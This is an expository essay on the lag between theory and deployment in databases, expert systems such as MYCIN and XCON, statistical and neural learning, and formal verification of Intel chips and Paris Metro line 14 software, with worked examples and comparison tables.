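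Older products kept their lead for some time after relational ones went on sale. Haigh cites internal reports from a software company that ranked TOTAL, a non-relational product, first in 1981 with 4,171 installations, and IMS second with about 1,500. The Register (2011) credits faster hardware with helping relational systems take the lead during the 1980s. By 1990, according to *Database Systems*, an account of research in the field, virtually every database system offered an SQL interface, including those that still used trees or networks underneath. That makes 1990, 20 years after Codd's paper, a reasonable date for routine use, although Haigh finds that relational systems displaced IMS only gradually during the 1990s.

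### What each side kept

Relational products kept Codd's tables and keys, and kept queries separate from storage. In *More Data Independence and the History of the Relational Model* (2025), Jaffray emphasises Codd's later rule that a relational database must represent all information as values in tables. An index may speed up a search, but it contains only facts that are also in the tables.

The products kept less closely to the idea that a table is a set, because SQL allows duplicate rows. If two employees each earn $20,000, a query for salaries returns that figure twice unless the programmer asks for distinct values, whereas a relation would contain it once. Keeping duplicates saves time, since removing them takes extra work, often a sort. SQL tables also still have a column order, which Codd wanted users to be able to ignore.

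SQL's designers expected that ordinary words like SELECT would let people without technical training, such as managers, write their own queries. Haigh finds that the queries remained complicated enough to need a programmer, a specially written application or a trained specialist.

The older systems kept many of their largest users. In 2011 Bachman told The Register that about a thousand installations of IDMS, a CODASYL-style product, were still running on large IBM mainframes, and took this as a reason to doubt that relational databases suited very heavy workloads. But he also said that big systems are very hard to replace whatever their merits, so their survival is weak evidence for his doubt. Haigh credits the CODASYL committee with popularising the term "database management system", and with the word "schema", which relational products still use for the logical layout of a database. Some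 newer databases, including MongoDB, have gone back to storing records inside other records, and Stonebraker argues that their designers have not learned from the 1970s.

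## Expert systems against statistical learning

Codd's theory survived competition from older products, but theory did less well in a similar contest in artificial intelligence. An expert system is a program that handles a specialist's problems using knowledge its developers have written down, usually as if-then rules. A statistical learning system instead has adjustable numbers that an algorithm sets by working through examples. Expert systems attracted most of the commercial excitement in the 1980s, but statistical systems later took over nearly every task on which the two competed.

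Expert systems were theory-first only in a loose sense. In 1958 the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed the Advice Taker, a program that people could improve by telling it new facts, without reprogramming it. *Major Lessons from This Work*, by the developers of the medical program MYCIN, describes this as a goal of all later such work. DENDRAL, begun at Stanford in the mid-1960s to work out the structure of molecules from instrument readings, added a theory of expertise. According to *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, it was the first AI program to emphasise specialised knowledge over general problem-solving methods. But no theorem guaranteed that such programs would work. In MYCIN, "if A then B" meant only that A was evidence for B, and the developers called their work a series of experiments.

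Statistical learning used more mathematics than expert systems did. Two of its main methods, hidden Markov models and support vector machines, began as theorems and were also theory-first programmes. But researchers judged them by their error rates on unseen examples, and dropped them when another method made fewer errors. Neural networks, which had the weakest theory of all these approaches, usually replaced them.

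### How MYCIN reasoned

MYCIN, begun at Stanford in 1972, recommended antibiotics for serious infections, often before the laboratory had identified the organism. Van Melle (1978), in *The Structure of the MYCIN System*, reports that it grew to about 500 rules. The program worked backwards from what it needed to know. One of van Melle's examples concerns a bacterium grown from a patient's blood, which may be causing the illness or may just have contaminated the sample:

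1. MYCIN needs to decide which organisms to treat. One rule makes treatment definite (1.0) if the infection and the organism's identity are known and the organism is associated with significant disease.
2. To establish significant disease, it tries another rule. If the sample came from a normally sterile site, such as blood, and the organism is not a contaminant, there is strong evidence (0.9) of significant disease.
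3. To find out about contamination, it tries a third rule. If the organism came from blood, is gram-positive (a result of a standard laboratory stain), and grew in a culture with added penicillinase, there is weak evidence (0.4) that it is a contaminant.
4. MYCIN has the first two of these facts but not the third, so it asks the doctor whether the laboratory added penicillinase.

A doctor who typed WHY at this point would see the third rule, and typing it again would bring up the second. The numbers are certainty factors, which run from −1 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Another rule assigns a certainty of 0.6 to the conclusion that an organism is *Bacteroides* if it is gram-negative, rod-shaped and anaerobic. If the doctor is sure of the first two conditions but only 0.8 sure of the third, MYCIN multiplies the rule's 0.6 by the lowest of the three values, giving 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.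 A second rule supporting the same conclusion at 0.5 raises the total to 0.48 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.48) = 0.74.

That last formula treats the two rules as independent evidence, which medical findings often aren't. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* explains that the team started from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, but later rejected a purely probabilistic reading of the numbers. *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) describes MYCIN as a forerunner of causal probabilistic networks, which handle uncertainty more rigorously, so the two traditions were never fully separate.

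### The blind evaluation of 1979

In two early evaluations, specialists approved of about 75 per cent of MYCIN's advice on blood infections. They knew they were grading a computer, and *The Problem of Evaluation* reports evidence that this changed their standards, perhaps making them stricter. Nobody knew what approval rate a human expert's advice would have received.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program's prescriptions for meningitis with those written by people. A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries, and the team added the treatment each patient had actually received. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated all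 100 prescriptions without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a program.

| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable" (of 80) | Cases acceptable to most raters (of 10) | Cases where a treatable organism was missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
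| Average of five faculty specialists | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by two ratings out of 80, which suggests it was about as good as the specialists. Ten cases are too few to conclude more. The specialists also disagreed with each other. In one of the three cases where MYCIN failed to win a majority, it prescribed penicillin alone, as did four of the raters, while the other four wanted to add a second drug.

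MYCIN never entered routine clinical use, and active work on it had stopped by late 1978, before these results appeared. Yu and colleagues listed legal implications among the unresolved questions, but *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems* gives more ordinary reasons. A doctor would have had to find a terminal, log on, and type in laboratory results that other Stanford computers already held. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take 30 minutes to an hour. Most doctors were also satisfied with how they chose antibiotics. Two of the team's medical experts were leaving Stanford, and within five years a new generation of antibiotics had made MYCIN's knowledge obsolete.

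The group's next program, ONCOCIN, helped doctors follow chemotherapy plans and went into limited use at a Stanford clinic in May 1981. Using it took five to seven minutes and replaced filling in a form by hand. To get it working quickly, its designers avoided the problem of inexact reasoning, which had been one of the main theoretical interests of the research on MYCIN.

### XCON at Digital Equipment

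The best-known commercial expert system, John McDermott's R1 (later called XCON), configured computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). Customers could choose from hundreds of components, and staff had to check that each order was complete and work out how the parts fitted together. DEC had failed to automate this with conventional programs before it turned to McDermott, of Carnegie Mellon University, in December 1978.

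In *The Formative Years*, McDermott describes a prototype with about 250 rules in April 1979 and a version with 750 that September. Handling special situations had taken twice as many rules as the basic task. In a formal test, six experts checked the program's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, ten of them at a level of detail that human configurers did not work out. DEC began regular use in January 1980, 22 years after McCarthy's proposal and about 15 after DENDRAL began. Chemists were using DENDRAL's programs by the mid-1970s, however, which may count as an earlier deployment.

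The early results disappointed people at DEC, who had expected XCON to get 90 per cent of orders right soon. From May to December 1980, factory staff filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. Roughly a fifth of the reports were misunderstandings and another fifth came from bad input, so XCON was at fault in perhaps 24 per cent of orders, about the same rate as in the test. XCON also added any necessary component that an order lacked, but the factory wanted to build what it could and ask the customer about the rest.

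XCON did improve. By 1986 it had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon*, which gives an unaudited estimate of about $25 million in annual savings. Its upkeep also grew. DEC planned a group of 12 people to run it, most of whom had no background in AI. Polit, a DEC employee, reports in *R1 And Beyond* that the program had reached 2,500 rules and suggests that maintenance is probably the largest cost of an expert system. By 1987 it had 6,200 rules, about half of which changed every year, according to *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway and colleagues, 1987). That works out at about 12 rules every working day. The program still performed well, but it had become so hard to change that DEC was rewriting it in a new language.

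### Cyc

In 1984, at a research consortium in Texas, Douglas Lenat began Cyc, an attempt to overcome the narrowness of expert systems by writing down far more knowledge. He thought programs like MYCIN failed outside their specialities because they lacked common sense, such as the knowledge that people who die stay dead or that a wet towel makes other things damp. He planned for a team to enter this knowledge by hand, in a form of logic, until the program knew enough to learn the rest by reading. In the 1980s he expected this to take about ten years.

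Cyc's staff entered millions of statements, and the company Lenat formed in the 1990s sold applications to businesses and government agencies, so Cyc reached first deployment in a limited sense. It never became able to learn on its own by reading, and other AI developers did not adopt it as a shared foundation. It still had not met these goals when Lenat died in 2023, which makes it a censored case with a lower bound of 39 years. By then, language models trained on ordinary text could answer many of the common-sense questions that had motivated the project, though without Cyc's traceable chains of reasoning.

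### Speech recognition

In speech recognition the two approaches competed on the same task. From 1971 to 1976 the US defence research agency DARPA funded several teams to build a system that could understand connected speech with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10 per cent. Hearsay-II, at Carnegie Mellon, resembled several expert systems working together. Separate modules for sounds, syllables, words and grammar added hypotheses to a shared workspace, where other modules could revise them. Harpy, at the same university, combined all this knowledge into one network and searched it for the path that best matched the sound. Harpy met DARPA's target, with about 5 per cent errors on a vocabulary of 1,011 words.

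Harpy's single network came from Dragon, a program James Baker had built there using hidden Markov models. Leonard Baum and colleagues had published the mathematics of these models from 1966 onwards, with no product in mind. A hidden Markov model describes a system that moves between states nobody can observe, each of which produces observable signals with certain probabilities. In speech, the hidden states are the sounds a speaker intends, and the signals are acoustic measurements taken about a hundred times a second.

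Suppose there are only two states, an *s* and a vowel. From one measurement to the next, the speaker stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and switches with probability 0.1. An *s* registers as a hiss 80 per cent of the time and a buzz 20 per cent, and a vowel registers as a buzz 90 per cent of the time. The microphone picks up hiss, buzz, hiss. Both of the following explanations start with an *s* that hisses, so only the last two measurements distinguish them:

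- *s, s, s*: (0.9 × 0.2) × (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.1296
- *s, vowel, s*: (0.1 × 0.9) × (0.1 × 0.8) = 0.0072

The first is 18 times more probable, so the recogniser treats the buzz as noise. Real systems have thousands of states and find the best path with Viterbi's algorithm, which comes from coding theory. Baum's group had also proved that a simple procedure for adjusting the probabilities to fit recorded speech never makes the fit worse. The proof covers only the fitting procedure, and the model still misdescribes speech, because each measurement depends on earlier ones in ways the model ignores.

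At IBM, a group led by Frederick Jelinek from 1972 treated speech as a message sent over a noisy channel, an idea taken from Shannon. Their recogniser looked for the words W that maximised

P(sound | W) × P(W)

where a hidden Markov model supplied the first term and counts of word sequences in ordinary text supplied the second. By the later 1980s IBM had an experimental system with a 20,000-word vocabulary, though speakers had to pause between words. Baker and his wife Janet had meanwhile founded Dragon Systems, which released DragonDictate in 1990. It also required pauses. Dragon's first general dictation product for continuous speech followed in 1997.

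DragonDictate came 24 years after Baum's first paper and 15 years after Baker's program. During the 1980s DARPA began testing its contractors on shared recordings and publishing their error rates, and by the early 1990s almost every serious system used hidden Markov models. Around 2010 researchers put a neural network in place of the part that scored the sounds. Google and Microsoft were using such networks by 2012, and later systems dropped the Markov model altogether.

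### Machine translation

Rule-based translation systems were in use long before statistical ones existed. The US Air Force used SYSTRAN, which relied on large dictionaries and hand-written grammar rules, from 1970, and the European Commission adopted it in 1976. The mathematician Warren Weaver had suggested in 1949 that translation might be treated as code-breaking, with the help of statistics, but little text was then in digital form and no computer could have processed it.

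Jelinek's colleagues at IBM took up the idea in 1988, using the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. Their simplest model learns which words correspond without a dictionary. Suppose it is trained on two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At first every pairing is equally likely, so "the" and "house" each get half the credit for "la" and half for "maison". Over both pairs, "the" gets a total credit of 1 for "la" but only 0.5 each for "maison" and "fleur". The estimated probability that "the" produces "la" therefore rises from a third to 0.5, and repeating the calculation with the new estimates raises it to 0.6. The probability that "house" produces "maison" rises from a third to 0.5 and then to 0.57. With millions of sentences, the same arithmetic yields a usable dictionary.

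In government tests in the early 1990s, readers found IBM's translations more fluent than SYSTRAN's but less faithful to the original. Language Weaver was founded in 2002 to sell statistical translation, about 15 years after IBM's first paper. Google, whose translation service had relied on SYSTRAN, completed its switch to its own statistical system in 2007. Neural translation reached deployment much faster. Researchers showed in 2014 that a single neural network could translate a sentence, and Google began replacing its statistical system in 2016. SYSTRAN also launched a neural product that year.

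### Support vector machines and neural networks

Support vector machines are the purest theory-first programme in this group. In Moscow, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis asked when a rule that fits past examples will also work on new ones, and announced their answer in 1968, with full proofs in 1971. It depends on the flexibility of the set of rules the learner can choose from, which they measured by the largest number of points, h, that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. For straight lines on a flat surface, h is 3. With n examples, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 95 per cent:

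error on new cases ≤ error on the examples + √[(h(ln(2n/h) + 1) + 4.38)/n]

For straight lines and 1,000 examples, the last term is 0.16, so a line that misclassifies 5 per cent of the examples should misclassify at most 21 per cent of new cases. With 10,000 examples, the term falls to 0.06.

The theory favours simple rules, and a support vector machine applies this principle by choosing the boundary with the widest gap between the two groups. In 1992 Vapnik, by then at Bell Labs, and two colleagues found a way to give it curved boundaries with little extra computation. A boundary that takes account of every pair of pixels in an image of 16 by 16 pixels involves 32,896 products, but squaring a single sum over the 256 pixels has the same effect. A 1995 version could tolerate some misclassified examples. By about 2000 researchers were routinely using support vector machines to sort documents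 and recognise images. The first deployment is poorly documented, but the late 1990s is a reasonable estimate, a lag of nearly 30 years. Users mostly chose the settings by testing on held-back data, because the theory's guarantee was too loose to help.

Neural networks are older than expert systems. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a logical model of connected neurons in 1943, and in 1958 Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, which learned by adjusting the strength of its connections. Theorists soon proved that if a line could separate two classes of examples, the perceptron would find one after a finite number of mistakes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that simple perceptrons could not handle some easy-looking tasks, and interest declined. Networks with several layers can handle those tasks, and in 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams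 popularised backpropagation, a method for training such networks. In 1989 Yann LeCun's group at Bell Labs used it to train a network to read handwritten postcodes.

Brooks describes neural networks as "sixty years in the research making" in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, counting up to when they became dominant. Banks were already using LeCun's networks to read cheques in the mid-1990s, so first deployment came about 38 years after Rosenblatt's paper.

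In March 1995 Vapnik made two bets with Larry Jackel, who ran the Bell Labs department where both methods were being developed. Jackel bet that by 2000 somebody would have explained mathematically why large neural networks worked as well as they did, and he lost. Vapnik also lost his bet, which was that by 2005 no sensible person would still be using networks like those of 1995.

In 2012 a network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. Its five best guesses missed the right answer 15 per cent of the time, against 26 per cent for the runner-up. Entrants with support vector machines had won the previous two years. The network had 60 million adjustable numbers and only 1.2 million training images, so a bound like Vapnik and Chervonenkis's gives no guarantee of its accuracy on new photographs. In 2016 researchers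 showed that standard image networks could also memorise photographs with randomly assigned labels. A network's flexibility alone therefore can't explain its success with real labels.

| Programme | Statement | Demonstration | First deployment | Routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | 1958 | About 1970 | 1980, perhaps mid-1970s | 1980s, in narrow tasks | About 17 to 22 years |
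| Hidden Markov models in speech | 1966 | 1975 | 1990 | Late 1990s | 24 years |
| Statistical translation | 1988 | Early 1990s | About 2003 | 2007 | About 15 years |
| Support vector machines | 1968 | 1992 | Late 1990s | About 2000 | Nearly 30 years |
| Neural networks | 1958 | 1989 | Mid-1990s | After 2012 | About 38 years |

### Did data and computing power decide it?

The usual explanation for the victory of neural networks is that computers became fast enough and examples plentiful enough. The National Academies' *Reflections on Resurgence* (2020) gives both as reasons why early work on neural networks revived as deep learning. The 2012 ImageNet network supports this explanation, since it was recognisably a larger version of LeCun's from 1989. It trained for five or six days on two graphics cards, hardware that did not exist in 1989, using a collection of labelled photographs that would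 have been impractical to assemble before the web. The design had also improved, with simpler artificial neurons that trained faster and a technique that discouraged the network from memorising its training examples.

Speech recognition gives a cleaner test because researchers compared old and new methods on the same data. After training on 309 hours of telephone conversations, a system using the older way of scoring sounds got 27.4 per cent of words wrong, and one using a neural network got 18.5 per cent wrong. The older method needed about 2,000 hours, more than six times as much data, to reach 18.6 per cent, although training the neural network took far more computation. Harpy's advantage over Hearsay-II in 1976 also owed little to data or hardware, because the two teams had the same task and similar computers.

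More data could make a method harder to use. In its standard form, a support vector machine compares every example with every other, so ImageNet's 1.2 million images would require a table of 1.44 trillion entries. Contestants who used support vector machines on ImageNet had to use straight boundaries and image features designed by hand. A neural network's training time grows roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so its users could make use of each larger collection.

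Expert systems gained least from faster computing. Faster hardware would have shortened MYCIN's consultations, but it would not have kept the program's knowledge of antibiotics up to date. XCON took about 15 minutes of computing per order in 1980, and McDermott expected new software to cut this to about 1.5 minutes, but DEC's staff still had to find, write and check each new rule themselves.

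## Proof against testing in chips and railways

Neural networks won because researchers chose between methods by testing them. Software and chip designers also relied on tests, and from the late 1960s theorists tried to persuade them to use proof as well. Proof took about 20 years to come into use on railways and in chips, and most ordinary software is still built without it.

### Proving a loop correct

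Robert Floyd in 1967 and Tony Hoare in 1969 showed how to treat a program's correctness as a theorem. The programmer attaches statements about the program's variables, called assertions, to points in the code and proves that each is true whenever the machine reaches that point. Hoare wrote {P} S {Q} to mean that if P is true before the code S runs, Q is true when it finishes.

Loops are the hard part, because the machine may go round any number of times. The programmer needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and stays true after every pass. If I is the invariant and B is the condition for going round again, Hoare's rule is:

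if {I and B} S {I}, then {I} while B do S {I and not B}

One of Hoare's own examples divides x by y through repeated subtraction:

```
r := x
q := 0
while r ≥ y:
    r := r − y
    q := q + 1
```

To divide 17 by 5, the program takes (q, r) through (0, 17), (1, 12), (2, 7) and (3, 2), giving 3 with remainder 2. To prove that it works for all whole numbers with x ≥ 0 and y > 0, take the invariant to be "x = qy + r, and r ≥ 0":

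1. At the start, q is 0 and r is x, so qy + r = x.
2. Each pass changes qy + r into (q + 1)y + (r − y), which is the same number. The new r is not negative, because the loop only runs when r is at least y.
3. The loop stops only when r < y. So x = qy + r with 0 ≤ r < y, which is what quotient and remainder mean.
4. The loop does stop, because r falls by at least 1 on each pass and never goes below 0.

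Step 4 fails if y is 0, so the proof also reveals that the program needs y to be nonzero. Even for this program, testing every pair of 32-bit inputs would take about 585 years at a billion pairs a second, because there are 2⁶⁴ pairs. But to prove a real program correct, somebody may have to find an invariant for each of thousands of loops.

### Checking every state by machine

Clarke and Emerson in the United States and Sifakis in France independently founded a more automatic approach, model checking, in 1981, according to their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking*. In *The Birth of Model Checking* (2006), Clarke quotes the original argument that constructing a proof is tedious and, for a system with finitely many states, unnecessary. A program called a model checker can visit every state instead.

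Suppose two trains share a stretch of single track. Each is away, cleared to enter, or inside, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 combined states. The signalling clears a train whenever the other is not inside. Starting with both trains away, the model checker follows every possible move and finds this sequence:

(away, away) → (cleared, away) → (cleared, cleared) → (inside, cleared) → (inside, inside)

The last state is a collision. Engineers value such a counterexample because it shows exactly what went wrong. If they change the rule so that a train is cleared only when the other is away, the checker finds five reachable states, none with both trains inside, so the system is safe.

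The number of states multiplies with each added part, which researchers call the state explosion problem. Twenty trains with three possible states each have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, combined states, and a circuit with 100 one-bit memory cells has about 10³⁰. Early model checkers listed states one at a time and could handle perhaps 100,000.

Burch, Clarke and colleagues (1990) got round this in *Symbolic model checking* by describing whole sets of states at once. They used binary decision diagrams, which Randal Bryant had published in 1986. A binary decision diagram is a chart of yes-or-no questions about the bits, in which routes merge when everything after that point would be the same. For example, about 6 × 10²⁹ states of 100 bits contain an even number of 1s. After each bit, the diagram only has to record whether the count so far is odd or even, so it can describe the whole set with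 199 questions.

A symbolic model checker represents sets of states as diagrams. It starts with the initial states, adds those reachable in one more step, and repeats until the set stops growing. The title of Burch and colleagues' paper on the method refers to "10²⁰ states and beyond". Checking 10²⁰ states one at a time, at a billion a second, would take more than 3,000 years. Some diagrams become large, however, and Bryant proved that those for multiplication grow exponentially with the length of the numbers being multiplied.

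### The case against proof

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, observed that nobody had yet verified a working system and argued that nobody would. Mathematicians believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, retell it, use it and find its mistakes. An 1879 proof of the four-colour conjecture stood for 11 years before anyone found the flaw. No colleague would read a 20,000-line verification of a 300-line program, so its users would have to take it on trust.

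They also objected that no proof can cover the step from informal requirements to a formal specification. Real specifications, they argued, are long and keep changing (the payroll of the French railways needed more than 3,000 pay rates), and altering one line of a program may mean starting its proof again. They feared that designers who trusted a proof would leave out safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a language meant for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling errors because they expected none.

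The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied in a letter to the editor that the paper made some excellent observations but set up a false choice between ignoring verification and believing its most naive advocates. The paper's objection about specifications has held up much better than its argument about readers, which has aged worst because a computer can check a proof that no person would read.

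The verification projects of the time gave critics plenty of evidence. At SRI in California, researchers spent much of the 1970s designing the Provably Secure Operating System. They specified it in a formal language and proved a few illustrative properties, but nobody built the whole system. A group at UCLA built a secure version of the Unix operating system, but it ran slowly, and the group verified only about a fifth of its central code. Honeywell had more success with SCOMP, which earned the US government's highest security rating in the mid-1980s, although its proof covered only the design and not the code.

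A British Ministry of Defence laboratory designed VIPER, a microprocessor for safety-critical uses, and promoted it in the late 1980s as proven correct. Avra Cohn of Cambridge had used a theorem prover to show that a fairly abstract model of the chip matched its specification, but the proof for the next, more detailed level was incomplete. For the levels below that, the laboratory relied on simulation and testing. Cohn warned publicly that a proof concerns a model, and that nobody can prove a physical chip correct. Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER, sued the ministry in 1991 for misrepresenting the chip. The company went into liquidation before the case came to court, so no judge ruled on how much of a design a proof must cover before a seller may call it proven.

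### How software became reliable without it

Hoare (1996), one of the founders of the field, accepted in *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* that its warnings had been wrong. He recalled predictions from 20 years earlier that errors would severely limit the size of programs. By 1996 telephone exchanges were running tens of millions of lines of code, with thousands of updates a year. Hoare also cited an analysis in which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie attributed only ten or so of several thousand computer-related deaths to software errors. Little ordinary code controlled anything dangerous, so the low count doesn't show that such code was safe.

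Hoare gave most of the credit to ordinary engineering. Experienced designers reviewed each stage of a project before the next could start. Good managers treated a failed test as evidence of a fault in how the team worked, and corrected that as well as the code. Programmers also built in extra protection, as a civil engineer makes a beam stronger than necessary. Some systems ran "software audits", programs that looked for implausible records and reset them to safe values. In one kind of embedded system, these audits increased the average time between crashes from hours to months.

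Debugging worked better than theorists expected because people use programs in very repetitive ways, so they soon run into the errors on the paths they use and rarely meet the others. Hoare imagined a mature system in which each remaining error would appear about once in 5,000 years. If users still report 100 new errors a year, the code must contain about 500,000. Correcting every reported error for 1,000 years would remove only a fifth of them, so it may be sensible to leave the remaining errors alone.

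Programmers estimated that they spent nearly half their time correcting errors. Theory had also helped indirectly. Most programmers had stopped using unrestricted jumps in their code, and IBM's managers had agreed to this partly because of a theorem showing that any program can be written without them. Theory also supplied the idea behind modern languages' automatic checks that a program does not use, say, a name where it needs a number. Hoare estimated the gap between research and practice at about 20 years and thought it was healthy, because a company that adopts unfinished research fails if the research fails.

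### The Pentium bug and Intel's use of proof

Hoare's explanation depends on rare errors doing little harm, but Intel had just had an expensive one. Its Pentium processor, released in 1993, divided numbers quickly by finding two bits of the answer at a time. At each step it looked up the next digit (−2, −1, 0, 1 or 2) in a table, subtracted that multiple of the divisor from the remainder, and multiplied the result by 4. This is a more elaborate version of Hoare's division loop, and its invariant is that the remainder's magnitude must be at most 8/3 of the divisor. Subtracting the right multiple brings it down to at most 2/3 of the divisor, so after multiplying by 4 it is again at most 8/3.

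Ken Shirriff, who examined the Pentium chip under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), found that 16 of the 2,048 entries in its division table were missing because of a mathematical mistake in setting the table's boundary. Intel had reported five missing entries and blamed a faulty script. Only five of the 16 could cause errors, and these contained 0 instead of 2. If the remainder is 2.6 times the divisor, the correct digit gives (2.6 − 2) × 4 = 2.4, which is in range, but a 0 gives 10.4, and later digits can never correct the error. An attempt to prove that each step keeps the remainder in range would have failed at those five entries.

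Tests were unlikely to find the Pentium's division errors, because only about one division in 9 billion went wrong. Intel's own tests found the flaw in May 1994, when the chip was already on sale, and the company quietly corrected later versions. That October the mathematician Thomas Nicely noticed wrong answers in calculations with prime numbers. Intel at first offered replacements only to customers who could show that they needed the accuracy. It dropped that condition in December, a week after IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers. Intel's *1994 Annual Report* records a $475 million charge for the flaw.

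AMD, a competitor, had its K5 processor's division method proved correct with a theorem prover before the chip went on sale in 1996. Intel has made proving arithmetic circuits correct a focus since the bug, according to Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021). It first verified the arithmetic of the Pentium Pro as a research project, then made proof part of the development of the Pentium 4, released in 2000. Engineers recorded 7,855 logic errors in that design before sending it for manufacture. They found just over 100 of these through proof, but the team believed that about 20 of those would have escaped every other check at that stage. One affected multiplication for roughly one in 5 × 10²⁰ random pairs of numbers.

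Intel went furthest with the Core i7, released in 2008. Its engineers used proof as the main check on the part of the chip that carries out calculations, which handles more than 2,700 kinds of internal instruction (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009, *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine*). They relied on symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on symbols such as *a* and *b* instead of particular numbers and compares the resulting formula with the specification. Division and multiplication were too complex to check all at once, so the engineers split them into steps.

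The work took about 20 person-years and needed about as many people as testing would have. Intel still ran early tests on this part of the chip, but it dropped the long final stage, in which engineers generate random inputs until they have covered every situation they can think of. Three errors reached the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other major part of the design. Tests of the whole chip caught two more that the proofs had missed. Of these five, two came from proofs that were not finished in time and three from mistakes in the formal specification, a kind of error that De Millo and colleagues had said no proof could rule out.

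Kaivola and colleagues also explain why companies find it hard to adopt proof gradually. If engineers still test a design thoroughly, testing finds most of the errors and gets the credit. A small amount of proof finds nothing new, and a large amount takes a lot of work to find a few rare errors. Proving one part of a block doesn't save much testing either, because testers still have to exercise that part to reach problems they haven't thought of. Most of the savings come only when proof replaces testing for a whole block, and Intel needed about a decade of work on earlier processors before it could do that.

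### Paris Metro line 14

Railways adopted proof a little earlier. RATP, the Paris transport operator, introduced SACEM, a computer system that controls train speeds on RER line A. Techniques de l'Ingénieur, a French engineering reference work, dates its start to 1988 and credits it with raising the line's capacity by almost 20 per cent. *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2016) reports that the software passed its planned tests, but unsafe behaviour then appeared in trials on the track. Experts worked through proofs of the program by hand and found safety errors that the tests had missed.

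One of those experts, Jean-Raymond Abrial, developed the B method, in which proof guides the writing of a program from the start. The developer first writes a specification in the language of set theory, then replaces it with increasingly detailed versions until one can be translated directly into code. At each stage, software generates proof obligations, the statements that must be true for the new version to satisfy the old one. Suppose the specification allows a train to advance any distance up to d, the distance to the next obstacle, and the next version sets the limit at d − 50 metres, or 0 if that is negative. The obligation is that this limit never exceeds d when d ≥ 0.

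*Error-free software development for critical systems using the B-Methodology* (1992) reports that developers had used the method on two train-control programs of about 3,000 and 15,000 lines. The software for Line 14, a new driverless metro, was much larger. From 1993, RATP paid to turn the B tools into an industrial product, and in 1995 it required its supplier, Matra, to use them. Developers wrote more than 110,000 lines of B, which became 86,000 lines of Ada code. *Formal methods scalability, some real-world figures*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, gives the number of proof obligations as 27,800. Software proved all but 8.1 per cent of them, and people spent 7.1 person-months proving the remaining 2,250 or so.

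The line opened in October 1998. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007) reports that nobody had found an error in the safety-critical software since the proofs were completed, either in testing or in nine years of service, and that the software was still at version 1.0. The company that sells the B tools promotes this record, but Bonvoisin, writing for the operator, also says that the software never needed modification. The proofs covered only the functions that affect safety. Developers still tested the finished system, so the record reflects both proof and testing.

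RATP could not make the whole industry follow. A European standard of 2001 highly recommended formal methods for the most critical railway software but still allowed suppliers to rely on tests. Only two signalling suppliers were using B at the time, and competition rules required RATP to accept any method of equivalent strength. RATP therefore developed tools for proving software that suppliers had already written in their own way. Bonvoisin reports that RATP's own checks of this kind always found unsafe errors that the supplier's validation had missed, and that replacing validation tests with proof cut the total validation work by about a quarter.

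| Programme | Statement | Demonstration | First deployment | Routine use | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program proof, in railways | 1967–69 | About 1988 | About 1988 | 2000s, at some suppliers | About 20 years |
| Model checking, in chips | 1981 | Early 1990s | 2000, perhaps earlier | 2000s | Up to 19 years |

Both lags are close to Hoare's 20 years. The first would be a few years shorter if it counted SCOMP, whose proof went no further than the design. The date of routine use in chips is based mainly on Intel. *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* (2021) says that full verification of the calculating part had been standard in virtually all Core processors for two decades. The National Academies report that chip designers generally now use formal techniques routinely, with commercial tools, whereas in 1990 verification was still mostly a research topic.

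### Why chips and railways came first

Chipmakers and railways had a reason to pay for finding the last few errors before release, and proof has its greatest advantage over tests in finding those errors. Intel could not correct the division table in a Pentium it had already sold, whereas a software company can usually send its customers a correction. A railway signalling error can kill people before anyone reports it.

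They also had something definite to prove. A 1985 standard specifies the correct result of a floating-point division down to the last bit, and the standard doesn't change from one processor to the next. Intel could reuse much of its verification work on later chips, and railway suppliers could reuse their B models on later metros. The critical part of each system was small enough to isolate. The railway operator also had engineers who understood the method and enough buying power to impose it on a supplier.

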